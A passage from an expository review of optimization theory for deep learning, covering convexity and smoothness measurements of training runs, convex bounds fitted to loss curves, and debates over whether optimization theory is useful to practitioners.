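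The standard convex proof tracks the distance from the weights to a fixed target w*, usually the minimum. If g is the batch gradient, one SGD step changes that distance by

‖w⁺ − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η g·(w − w*) + η²‖g‖²

Let D be the starting distance and suppose that the average squared length of the batch gradients never exceeds G². Adding up T steps and averaging over the random batches gives

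average of ∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

So far the argument works for a loss of any shape. Convexity enters only in the next step, which replaces the left side with the excess loss by means of the inequality

f(w) − f(w*) ≤ ∇f(w)·(w − w*)

The convexity ratio is the right side of the inequality, summed over the run, divided by the left side, summed the same way. For a convex loss it is at least 1. If it is some c between 0 and 1, the proof still works, but its bound on the average excess loss is 1/c times as large. With D = 10, G = 1 and the best constant step size, the bound after a million steps is 0.01 at a ratio of 1 and 0.1 at a ratio of 0.1.

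The measured ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT. The convex proof therefore loses at most a factor of 2 on CIFAR-10 and 10 for BERT, which is mild compared with the constants in earlier sections. For GPT-2 the ratio was negative, meaning that the gradient, on balance, pointed the wrong way relative to the target. The loss still fell, which the convex proof cannot explain.

Nobody knows the minimum of a real network's loss, so in practice the final weights of a run usually take the place of w*. That choice biases the result. The averaging step above needs a target that does not depend on the batches, but the final weights are the sum of all the steps taken. For plain SGD with a constant step size, setting w* to the final weights and adding up the first equation gives

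sum of g·(w − w*) = (D² + η²·sum of ‖g‖²)/(2η)

The right side is positive whatever the loss looks like, so with this target a positive sum is much weaker evidence than a negative one, unless the researchers compute the gradients from fresh batches.

In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between each batch gradient and the direction from the final weights to the current ones. Because the final weights are known only after training, they trained each network twice with identical random choices, first to obtain those weights and then to measure the angles. *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality* (2022) had introduced this method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the 2023 study, the cosine of the angle was positive at every step of the CIFAR-10 run and mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02. It was positive at nearly every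 step for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and above 0.05 after the second epoch for a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

Even cosines this small can bring the weights much closer to the target over many steps. If every gradient has a cosine of 0.01 and SGD takes the best possible step each time, the weights are 55 times closer to the target after 80,000 steps.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that a random walk, which has no loss, also produces positive cosines. With n steps left, the cosine between a random step and the direction to the end of the walk is about 1/√n. That is 0.005 with 40,000 steps left, not far below the CIFAR-10 values. They argue that networks differ because their cosines stay roughly constant for most of training, whereas a random walk's cosines rise towards the end. Varying the length of training from 100 to 280 epochs made little difference to the cosines until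 the last part of each run. They also constructed two simple functions, one convex but noisy and one noise-free but far from convex, on which the cosine repeatedly turned negative. Training paths seem to be more regular for networks than for these functions, but it is unclear how much of the alignment comes from the loss and how much from the choice of target. Islamov and colleagues' LSTM, measured against the same kind of target, is a counterexample from early training.

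### Smoothness estimates that follow the step size

To estimate smoothness, Tran and colleagues divided the change in the gradient over one step by the length of the step. They computed both gradients on the same batch, which avoids the batch noise that complicated the layer-wise measurements on NanoGPT. The estimates stayed bounded in every run, but the bound was often between 10³ and 10⁶. Under a proof that sets η = 1/L, the step size would be between 0.000001 and 0.001, while the tuned step size for SGD on CIFAR-10 started at 0.1.

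The estimates grew as the step size fell. On CIFAR-10 and for BERT they rose towards the end of training, as the schedule brought the step size close to zero, and on ImageNet they jumped each time the step size was cut. When the researchers kept the step size constant, the estimates typically fell quickly at first, then rose to a plateau, which is the pattern of the edge of stability. In a repeat of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments on two networks, the estimate followed the sharpness closely and took much less computation.

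A single L for the whole run has to cover its most sharply curved part. If that part comes at the end, when the steps are already tiny, the proof requires equally tiny steps from the start. The number 10⁶ therefore depends partly on the schedule and isn't a fixed property of the loss.

### The gradient at the end of a step

In most non-convex proofs that assume smoothness or relaxed smoothness, all the guaranteed progress comes from the inner product of the gradient and the step, ∇f(w)·(w⁺ − w), which has to be negative. This term is hard to measure because the true gradient is unknown, and the batch gradient that produced the step gives a biased estimate. Suppose the loss is flat and the batch gradient g is 1 or −1 with equal probability. SGD moves by −ηg, so multiplying the step by the same g gives −η every time, which looks like progress.

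Tran and colleagues therefore used the next batch, which is independent of the step. Their update correlation is

g⁺·(w⁺ − w)

where g⁺ is the next batch's gradient at the new weights. On average, it measures whether the loss is still falling in the direction of travel when the step ends.

The update correlation was negative on average for two convex problems, squared error and logistic regression, but positive in nearly every deep-learning run. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, where it became positive once the researchers shuffled the text or switched to C4. They concluded that the classical analysis based on the descent lemma has a problem in practice, since it would suggest that the loss should rise. As a mechanism, they proposed that the optimizer bounces between the walls of a narrow ravine.

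A positive correlation does not imply a rising loss, even for the quadratic f(x) = (L/2)x². One GD step from x = 1 starts at a loss of 0.5L.

| Step size | New x | Update correlation | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/L | 0.5 | −0.25L | 0.125L |
| 1/L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5/L | −0.5 | +0.75L | 0.125L |
| 2/L | −1 | +2L | 0.5L |
| 2.5/L | −1.5 | +3.75L | 1.125L |

Steps of 0.5/L and 1.5/L reach the same loss, but the longer one crosses the minimum, so the gradient changes sign. Its correlation is +0.75L even though the loss falls by three quarters. The descent lemma predicts that fall exactly, because it uses the gradient at the start of the step and allows any η below 2/L. A positive correlation therefore means that proofs requiring η ≤ 1/L, which most do, don't apply, but it does not show that training is failing.

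Batch noise narrows the gap between the two conditions without closing it. On an L-smooth loss, plain SGD satisfies

average update correlation ≤ −η‖∇f‖² + η²L·E‖g‖²

average change in loss ≤ −η‖∇f‖² + η²L·E‖g‖²/2

If the correlation is positive, the noise and curvature term in the first line must be larger than the progress term η‖∇f‖². The second line still guarantees a decrease if the noise and curvature term is less than twice the progress term. With the curvature h along the step in place of L, the first line becomes an approximate equality. When the loss hardly changes per step, the balance from the previous section gives η²h·E‖g‖² ≈ 2η‖∇f‖², so the correlation is about +η‖∇f‖². A long training run makes most of its progress in steps that each lower the loss only slightly. This calculation therefore predicts positive correlations for such a run, which agrees with the bouncing that Tran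 and colleagues suspected.

### Random step lengths

Random scaling, which Cutkosky and colleagues used in the previous section, makes the measured product match the change in the loss even without smoothness. Tran and colleagues tested a version that randomises the length of the step itself. If the optimizer proposes a move Δ, the weights move by sΔ, where s is a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Then

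E[f(w + sΔ) − f(w)] = E[∇f(w + sΔ)·Δ]

To see why, let φ(s) = f(w + sΔ). The left side is the integral of e^(−s)(φ(s) − φ(0)) over all positive s. Integration by parts turns it into the integral of e^(−s)φ′(s), and φ′(s) is the inner product of Δ with the gradient at w + sΔ.

The researchers trained GPT-2 on the Pile for 50,000 steps with both optimizers, with and without random scaling. They kept running totals of the update correlation, the product with the unscaled move Δ, and the actual change in the loss on each batch. The update correlation total rose in every run. With random scaling, the total for the product with Δ fell and closely followed the change in the loss.

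The agreement shows that the formula holds despite batch noise in a real language model, but it does little to explain why training works. The formula is a theorem, so the total has to fall whenever the loss does. A convergence proof still has to explain why the optimizer keeps the product negative. Theorems from online learning explain this for some methods, though they guarantee only that training gets near a Goldstein stationary point. Tran and colleagues suggest designing new optimizers to keep the product as negative as possible.

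Random step lengths also change the training being measured. On the quadratic above, the proposed move at η = 1.5/L is −1.5. Multiplying that move by s raises the expected loss by 0.75L, whereas the fixed length lowers the loss by 0.375L. The rise equals the update correlation in the table because the gradient of a quadratic is linear. The stability limit with random lengths is therefore 1/L, half the usual limit.

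### The softened conclusion

When Tran and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2024, they wrote in the abstract that all the tested assumptions "fail to reliably capture optimization performance". They later retitled it *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* and rewrote the abstract to say that smoothness-based analyses fail in most scenarios, while the key identities of convex analysis often hold even though the loss isn't convex.

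The verdict is softer because the criterion changed. The first abstract is about assumptions, and a neural network's loss isn't convex however training goes. The revised abstract puts more weight on the inequalities that proofs use, and by that standard a ratio of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 counts as a partial success. But the closing section of the revised paper still states that the commonly assumed identities mostly don't hold, which is hard to reconcile with "often" in the abstract. The measurements support something in between, since the convex inequality held up to a factor of 2 or 10 in some runs but failed for GPT-2, the model most like those now in use.

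The positive correlations and large smoothness estimates show that standard proofs don't cover these runs at their actual step sizes. The loss may still have a finite smoothness constant L along the path, since the estimates stayed bounded.

### Convex bounds that fit the loss curves

Other researchers have compared the end result of a convex proof with real training, without checking the inequalities in between. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots a theoretical bound next to the loss of language models trained with AdamW. Defazio and colleagues proved the bound in 2023 for SGD on convex losses with kinks. It applies to the loss at the latest weights under any step-size schedule. Both curves drop suddenly when a schedule that has held the step size constant starts to lower it towards zero.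 The drop in the bound is pronounced only if the gradients don't shrink to zero during training. This is consistent with the measurements of Tran and colleagues, who found that gradient norms grew on ImageNet and hardly fell for GPT-2.

The bound also has testable implications for the step size. It implies that the best initial step size is about twice as large when the step size falls steadily from the start as when it falls only in the last 20% of training. This ratio matched almost exactly for a model with 124 million weights, and the steady schedule reached a loss of 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the other. The bound also implies that the step size should be roughly halved when a run is extended to twice its planned length. Doing so lowered the loss by around 0.01, which would otherwise have taken 6% more training. Schaipp and colleagues write that they cannot explain why a convex theory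 fits.

Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, used the same bound to predict the training loss. They fitted the distance D, the gradient limit G and the final loss to half of a run, then predicted the other half. The predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95) for ResNet-18 on ImageNet with SGD and AdamW, and for GPT-2 with AdamW and a variant of Muon. With a suitable schedule and a peak step size proportional to 1/√T, the bound also implies that the gap between the final loss and its limit shrinks like 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve it. Training runs of up to 500,000 steps and models with up to 7 billion weights followed this rule. *Universal scaling law* (2026) builds on these results and calls deep learning convex-like, although the loss is neither convex nor smooth.

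Bu and colleagues note that the proof needs the convex inequality to hold only at the points that training visits, both towards the minimum and between those points. The convexity ratio tests a summed version of the inequality towards the minimum, and Tran and colleagues found it negative for GPT-2, one of the models whose loss curves the bound fits well. The data and settings differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Still, the fit is no evidence for either inequality, because the fitted D and G no longer stand for a distance or a gradient, as Bu and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. They have shown that a formula with three adjustable numbers describes many loss curves, which is useful for planning a training run but doesn't show that the proof explains them. The formula also stops predicting the loss on new data when a network overfits badly.

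### Does the assumption predict which method works?

An inequality that holds in every run may still be useless for choosing between methods. Several recent studies therefore check whether an assumption holds more strongly where training goes better. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) does this by rotating the coordinate axes of weight space. Rotation makes no difference to SGD, but Adam divides each coordinate by its own scale, so its performance changes. An assumption that explains Adam should hold with better constants under rotations that help Adam than under rotations that hurt it. Zhang, Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 and tested three candidates, including a bound on the largest entry of the gradient and the L∞-smoothness used in the analysis of sign descent. They report that most theoretical assumptions don't capture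 the effect of rotation well.

Looser tests give more favourable results. Qi trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer and computed the correlation between the loss and bounds on it, over windows of 50 measurements. A high correlation means that the bound and the loss move together, but not that the bound is tight, because multiplying the bound by 1,000 would leave the correlation unchanged. *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) repeated the layer-wise smoothness measurement on GPT-2 models and found strong agreement, as Riabinin and colleagues had, but it followed the same procedure and did not compare optimizers.

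The quantity that a proof bounds can also be a poor measure of training progress. In *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun prove lower bounds on the average gradient norm for SGD, sign descent and Muon with momentum. These can exceed the upper bounds for the same methods without momentum, even when each uses its best constant step size. By that measure, momentum can make the worst case worse, although it often speeds up real training. Tran and colleagues' ImageNet runs suggest the same weakness, since the gradient norm rose while the optimizers kept making progress.

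## What a theorem with false assumptions is good for

A theorem whose assumptions fail for real networks can't guarantee that a training run will succeed, but researchers disagree about whether it is useful in other ways. Mark Schmidt discusses this question in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, an invited tutorial at ICML (2026). He starts from a contrast that the optimization researcher Dimitri Bertsekas drew between two cultures. Researchers in one treat convergence analysis as mathematics and value general statements with elegant proofs. Those in the other judge an algorithm by experiments on the problems it has to solve, and see little need for a proof if the algorithm looks promising.

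### Methods that spread without a proof

Schmidt's examples of influential methods come from the practical culture. Adam began as a course project at the University of Toronto, and the theorem published with it was false. Cosine annealing lowers the step size along half a cosine wave, an idea that Schmidt links to the circling growth of plant roots. AdamW was an attempt to fix a form of regularisation that hurt late in training. Muon came out of speedrunning and crowdsourcing on Twitter.

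Reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times. The final review summary noted that earlier versions had suffered "from a lack of theoretical justification", but that many other groups had since confirmed the improvement. Theorists have found provably optimal step-size sequences and versions of SGD that need no step size, but Schmidt says these results have had little effect on practice.

This comparison favours the practical culture because it includes only the unproved methods that succeeded. Schmidt also describes a huge literature of optimizers that work only in the papers that introduced them. In one track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 contest for training algorithms, a single entry beat the AdamW baseline. That entry, Schedule-Free AdamW, builds on averaging weights over time. Theorists analysed this technique around 1990 and proved that, near a solution, averaged SGD eventually handles noise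 as well as any method, including those that use second derivatives.

Schmidt asked other researchers whether optimization theory is useless to practitioners. Ben Recht answered, "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything." Marta Skreta worries about data, architecture and hyperparameters before the optimizer. Jason Lee would rather see people understand existing algorithms than propose new ones. James Martens finds theory "still a bit relevant", mainly because it distinguishes training dominated by the gradient from training dominated by noise. Martin Jaggi was pleasantly surprised that classic optimization questions have become prominent again. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), engineers usually choose Adam or AdamW without paying close attention to convergence guarantees.

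### Four levels of step-size theory

Schmidt sorts step-size rules into four levels according to how much they take into account. A loss with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other shows the difference:

f(x, y) = 50x² + y²/2

Here L is 100. The table gives the number of GD steps that one rule from each level needs to cut the loss by a factor of 1,000, starting from x = 1, y = 100.

| Level | What the step size takes into account | Rule | Steps |
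|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest curvature anywhere, for one step | Always 1/L | 344 |
| 2 | The curvature at the current weights, or the joint effect of several steps | 1.5/L and 2.9/L in turn | 156 |
| 3 | The size and direction of the current gradient | Go to the lowest point along the gradient | 173 |
| 4 | The loss at the end of the run | 1/100, then 1 | 2 |

The level-3 rule does worse than the level-2 rule here because this is the level-3 rule's worst starting point. The level-4 rule solves the problem exactly, since each step removes the error in one direction. Its steps also work in reverse order, although the first step then raises the loss 97-fold, so a rule that required the loss to fall at every step would exclude that order.

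The level-4 rule requires knowing both curvatures in advance. Engineers don't know these for a network, so they try complete schedules and keep the one that works best. Schmidt therefore places practice on level 4, most theory on level 1 and some theory on level 2, and asks theorists for more work on levels 3 and 4.

Level 2 can already make a large difference. In logistic regression, once the model gives every correct label a probability above 0.99, the curvature bound is about 1/25 of the global one, so GD can take steps about 25 times longer. This approach is harder to use with neural networks, because the optimizer influences the curvature. In Cohen and colleagues' test at the edge of stability, matching the step size to the current sharpness did worse than leaving it fixed.

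### Noise and batch size

Schmidt argues that even level-1 inequalities explain a lot about training. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's gradient and B the number of examples in a batch. The descent lemma with noise then guarantees that the expected loss falls if

η < (2/L) · 1/(1 + σ²/(B‖∇f‖²))

When the true gradient is much larger than the noise, the step size limit is nearly 2/L and SGD behaves like GD. When the noise is much larger, the limit is about 2B‖∇f‖²/(Lσ²), so a batch 100 times larger allows a step 100 times larger. Engineers found this linear scaling rule by experiment, and the inequality implies that it fails once the batch is large enough that noise no longer dominates. If σ² is 10,000 times ‖∇f‖², increasing the batch from one example to 100 multiplies the limit by about 99, but increasing it from one to a million multiplies the limit by only about 9,900.

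A similar argument helps to choose the batch size. With η = 1/L and the PL inequality, the bound on the loss gap shrinks quickly until it reaches σ²/(2μB). Training can stall above the target if the batch is too small, and a larger batch than necessary wastes computation. The batch size that needs the least computation is therefore proportional to σ² divided by the target gap, so halving the target gap doubles the batch size. Schmidt, who published on this with Friedlander in 2012, says that recent experimental papers have rediscovered the relation.

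These rules can still work when their assumptions are false, partly because L cancels out of them. A neural network has no global L, but the ratio between the step sizes for two noisy batch sizes doesn't depend on it. The formula for the step size itself does contain L, and the theory is a poor guide to choosing it. Schmidt deliberately left convergence rates out of the tutorial, so this defence applies to one-step inequalities and small examples, and gives little support to theorems about whole training runs.

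The inequalities also help explain why some methods fail. Guaranteed progress scales as ‖∇f‖^1.5 for Newton's method and ‖∇f‖² for GD, so Newton's guarantee is better only when the gradient is small. By then, noise usually dominates and curvature is no longer the main obstacle. Schmidt sees this as a reason why stochastic versions of Newton's method never became popular.

Variance reduction methods, which build gradient estimates whose noise vanishes as training converges, are a reason not to trust such reasoning too far. They are faster than SGD in theory and on many classical problems, but generally haven't helped in deep learning. Schmidt mentions a recent exception that did well with large batches, and suggests that the theory depends on the sharpest single batch, which matters less as batches grow.

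Schmidt now considers the optimism of 2015 misleading, because theory then focused on models with fixed features. On this view, theorists need models of how features change during training, and they should have been able to predict that networks would need normalisation layers before engineers discovered it.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think that such a theory is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. It aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than prove worst-case bounds. A worst-case bound has to cover artificial functions such as Carmon and colleagues' chain. An average-case prediction describes typical training runs, so an experiment can prove it wrong. It may use approximations without rigorous justification, such as the central flow, provided that experiments support them. The paper's 14 authors include Jeremy Cohen, who worked on central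 flows, and Arthur Jacot, who co-introduced the neural tangent kernel, so they are partly defending their own research.

The best practical example is μP, the feature-learning scaling for wide networks. It lets engineers tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In an experiment with Transformers on Wikipedia text, the best step size fell as width increased under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP.

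The network with m pairs of weights from the section on wide networks shows why. Suppose typical weights have size 1. If the output is the plain sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, the sharpness at a perfect fit is about 2m, so the largest stable step size is about 1/m, which falls from 0.01 for 100 pairs to 0.0001 for 10,000. If the output is the sum divided by m, the sharpness is about 2/m and the limit is about m. Setting the step size to η = η₀m then makes the limit on η₀ about 1 at every width. The theory behind μP assumes infinite width, which no network has, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well in practice.

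They also answer several reasons for doubting that a theory is possible or worthwhile:

- To the objection that decades of effort have failed, they reply that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments now give theorists quick feedback, and that major sciences took decades to develop.
- To the objection that solvable models are far simpler than language models, they reply that theories of small parts are already useful. They cite scaling laws, rules for step sizes and optimizers motivated by theory.
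- To the objection that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, they compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. They expect to need all three.
- To the objection that AI will understand itself first, they reply that theory is useful now and that people will probably work with AI on the main advances. For AI safety, they add, people need to oversee AI systems, and a theory that people can understand would help.

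Muon has been cited as an optimizer motivated by theory, while Schmidt lists it among methods that spread without a proof. Both descriptions are fair, because theory can suggest an algorithm without guaranteeing that it converges. Apart from momentum, Muon's update follows from the descent lemma when the length of a step is measured by its largest singular value.

### Objections to the programme

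*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it ironic that such a confident title rests on such weak applications. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about. It treats μP as the notable exception, but argues that researchers could have derived it by experiment or from simple toy models. The calculation above supports the point about μP, since it takes a few lines and doesn't need the general theory of infinitely wide networks. The post also cites engineers who said the academic theories haven't been useful for language models.

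Theory can do more than explain known facts. The theory of linear networks correctly predicted how switching to Muon would affect Dragutinović and colleagues' network, but that was a small, controlled experiment, so it doesn't show that the theory is useful in practice.

The critic also objects that learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded completely, because it doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned or provide a rigorous tool for auditing it. A commenter took the poor connection between sophisticated theory and the best language models as evidence that the missing explanation lies in the data. The critic replied that experiments in which networks fitted random labels had shown in 2016 that theory must take the data into account, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful.

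### Stating and testing assumptions

Some researchers propose changes in how theorists work and report results. Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers, and warns that "math for math's sake won't help". Simon and colleagues advise beginners to run experiments often and to value insight over technical difficulty, though they warn that conference reviewers tend to reward difficulty. Egor Shulgin's thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, argues that theory should be best at guiding practical choices, and measures smoothness on NanoGPT for that purpose.

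Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, observes that theorems about idealised networks rarely lead to observable predictions about real ones, so experiments can't refute them. The paper proposes deriving a "signature" from each idea, a measurable pattern that should appear in a realistic network if the idea is right, and then designing an experiment to look for it. For the neural tangent kernel, the signature is that a network's predictions early in training follow those of its linear approximation, and that the match improves with width and worsens as the network's features change. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing image networks of several widths with their linear approximations.

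Authors should name the networks and data their claim covers, say where they expect it to fail, and include a control in which the pattern should be absent. Reviewers should ask whether data could contradict the claim, and shouldn't reject a paper mainly because its theorems aren't fully general. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that researchers can unconsciously tune a targeted experiment to confirm a favourite idea, but argues that explicit signatures and controls reduce this risk. The NanoGPT measurements lacked such a control, so the fixed step length may have produced the constants.

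Authors can also explain what each assumption does. Tsipory and colleagues include a table listing every assumption in their proof about noisy training, its role and possible ways to relax it. For example, they assume bounded activation functions, but the proof needs this only in the last hidden layer, so the other layers can use GELU units, whose output has no upper limit.

The proof relies more heavily on the pull towards zero, which Tsipory and colleagues identify as the reason their method fails under the mean-field scaling. Under that scaling, the error from this pull is small only if β, the inverse of the noise temperature, is at least of order nm, where n is the number of examples and m is the width. But the kernel argument requires m to be at least of order βn. Together, these conditions would require m to be at least of order n²m, which is impossible for large n.

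Authors can't always tell whether the training process itself depends on an assumption or only their proof does. Finding out requires training networks that violate the assumption or proving the result without it. Tsipory and colleagues took the second approach and showed that activation functions don't need a continuous second derivative if their first derivative is bounded and doesn't change too quickly.
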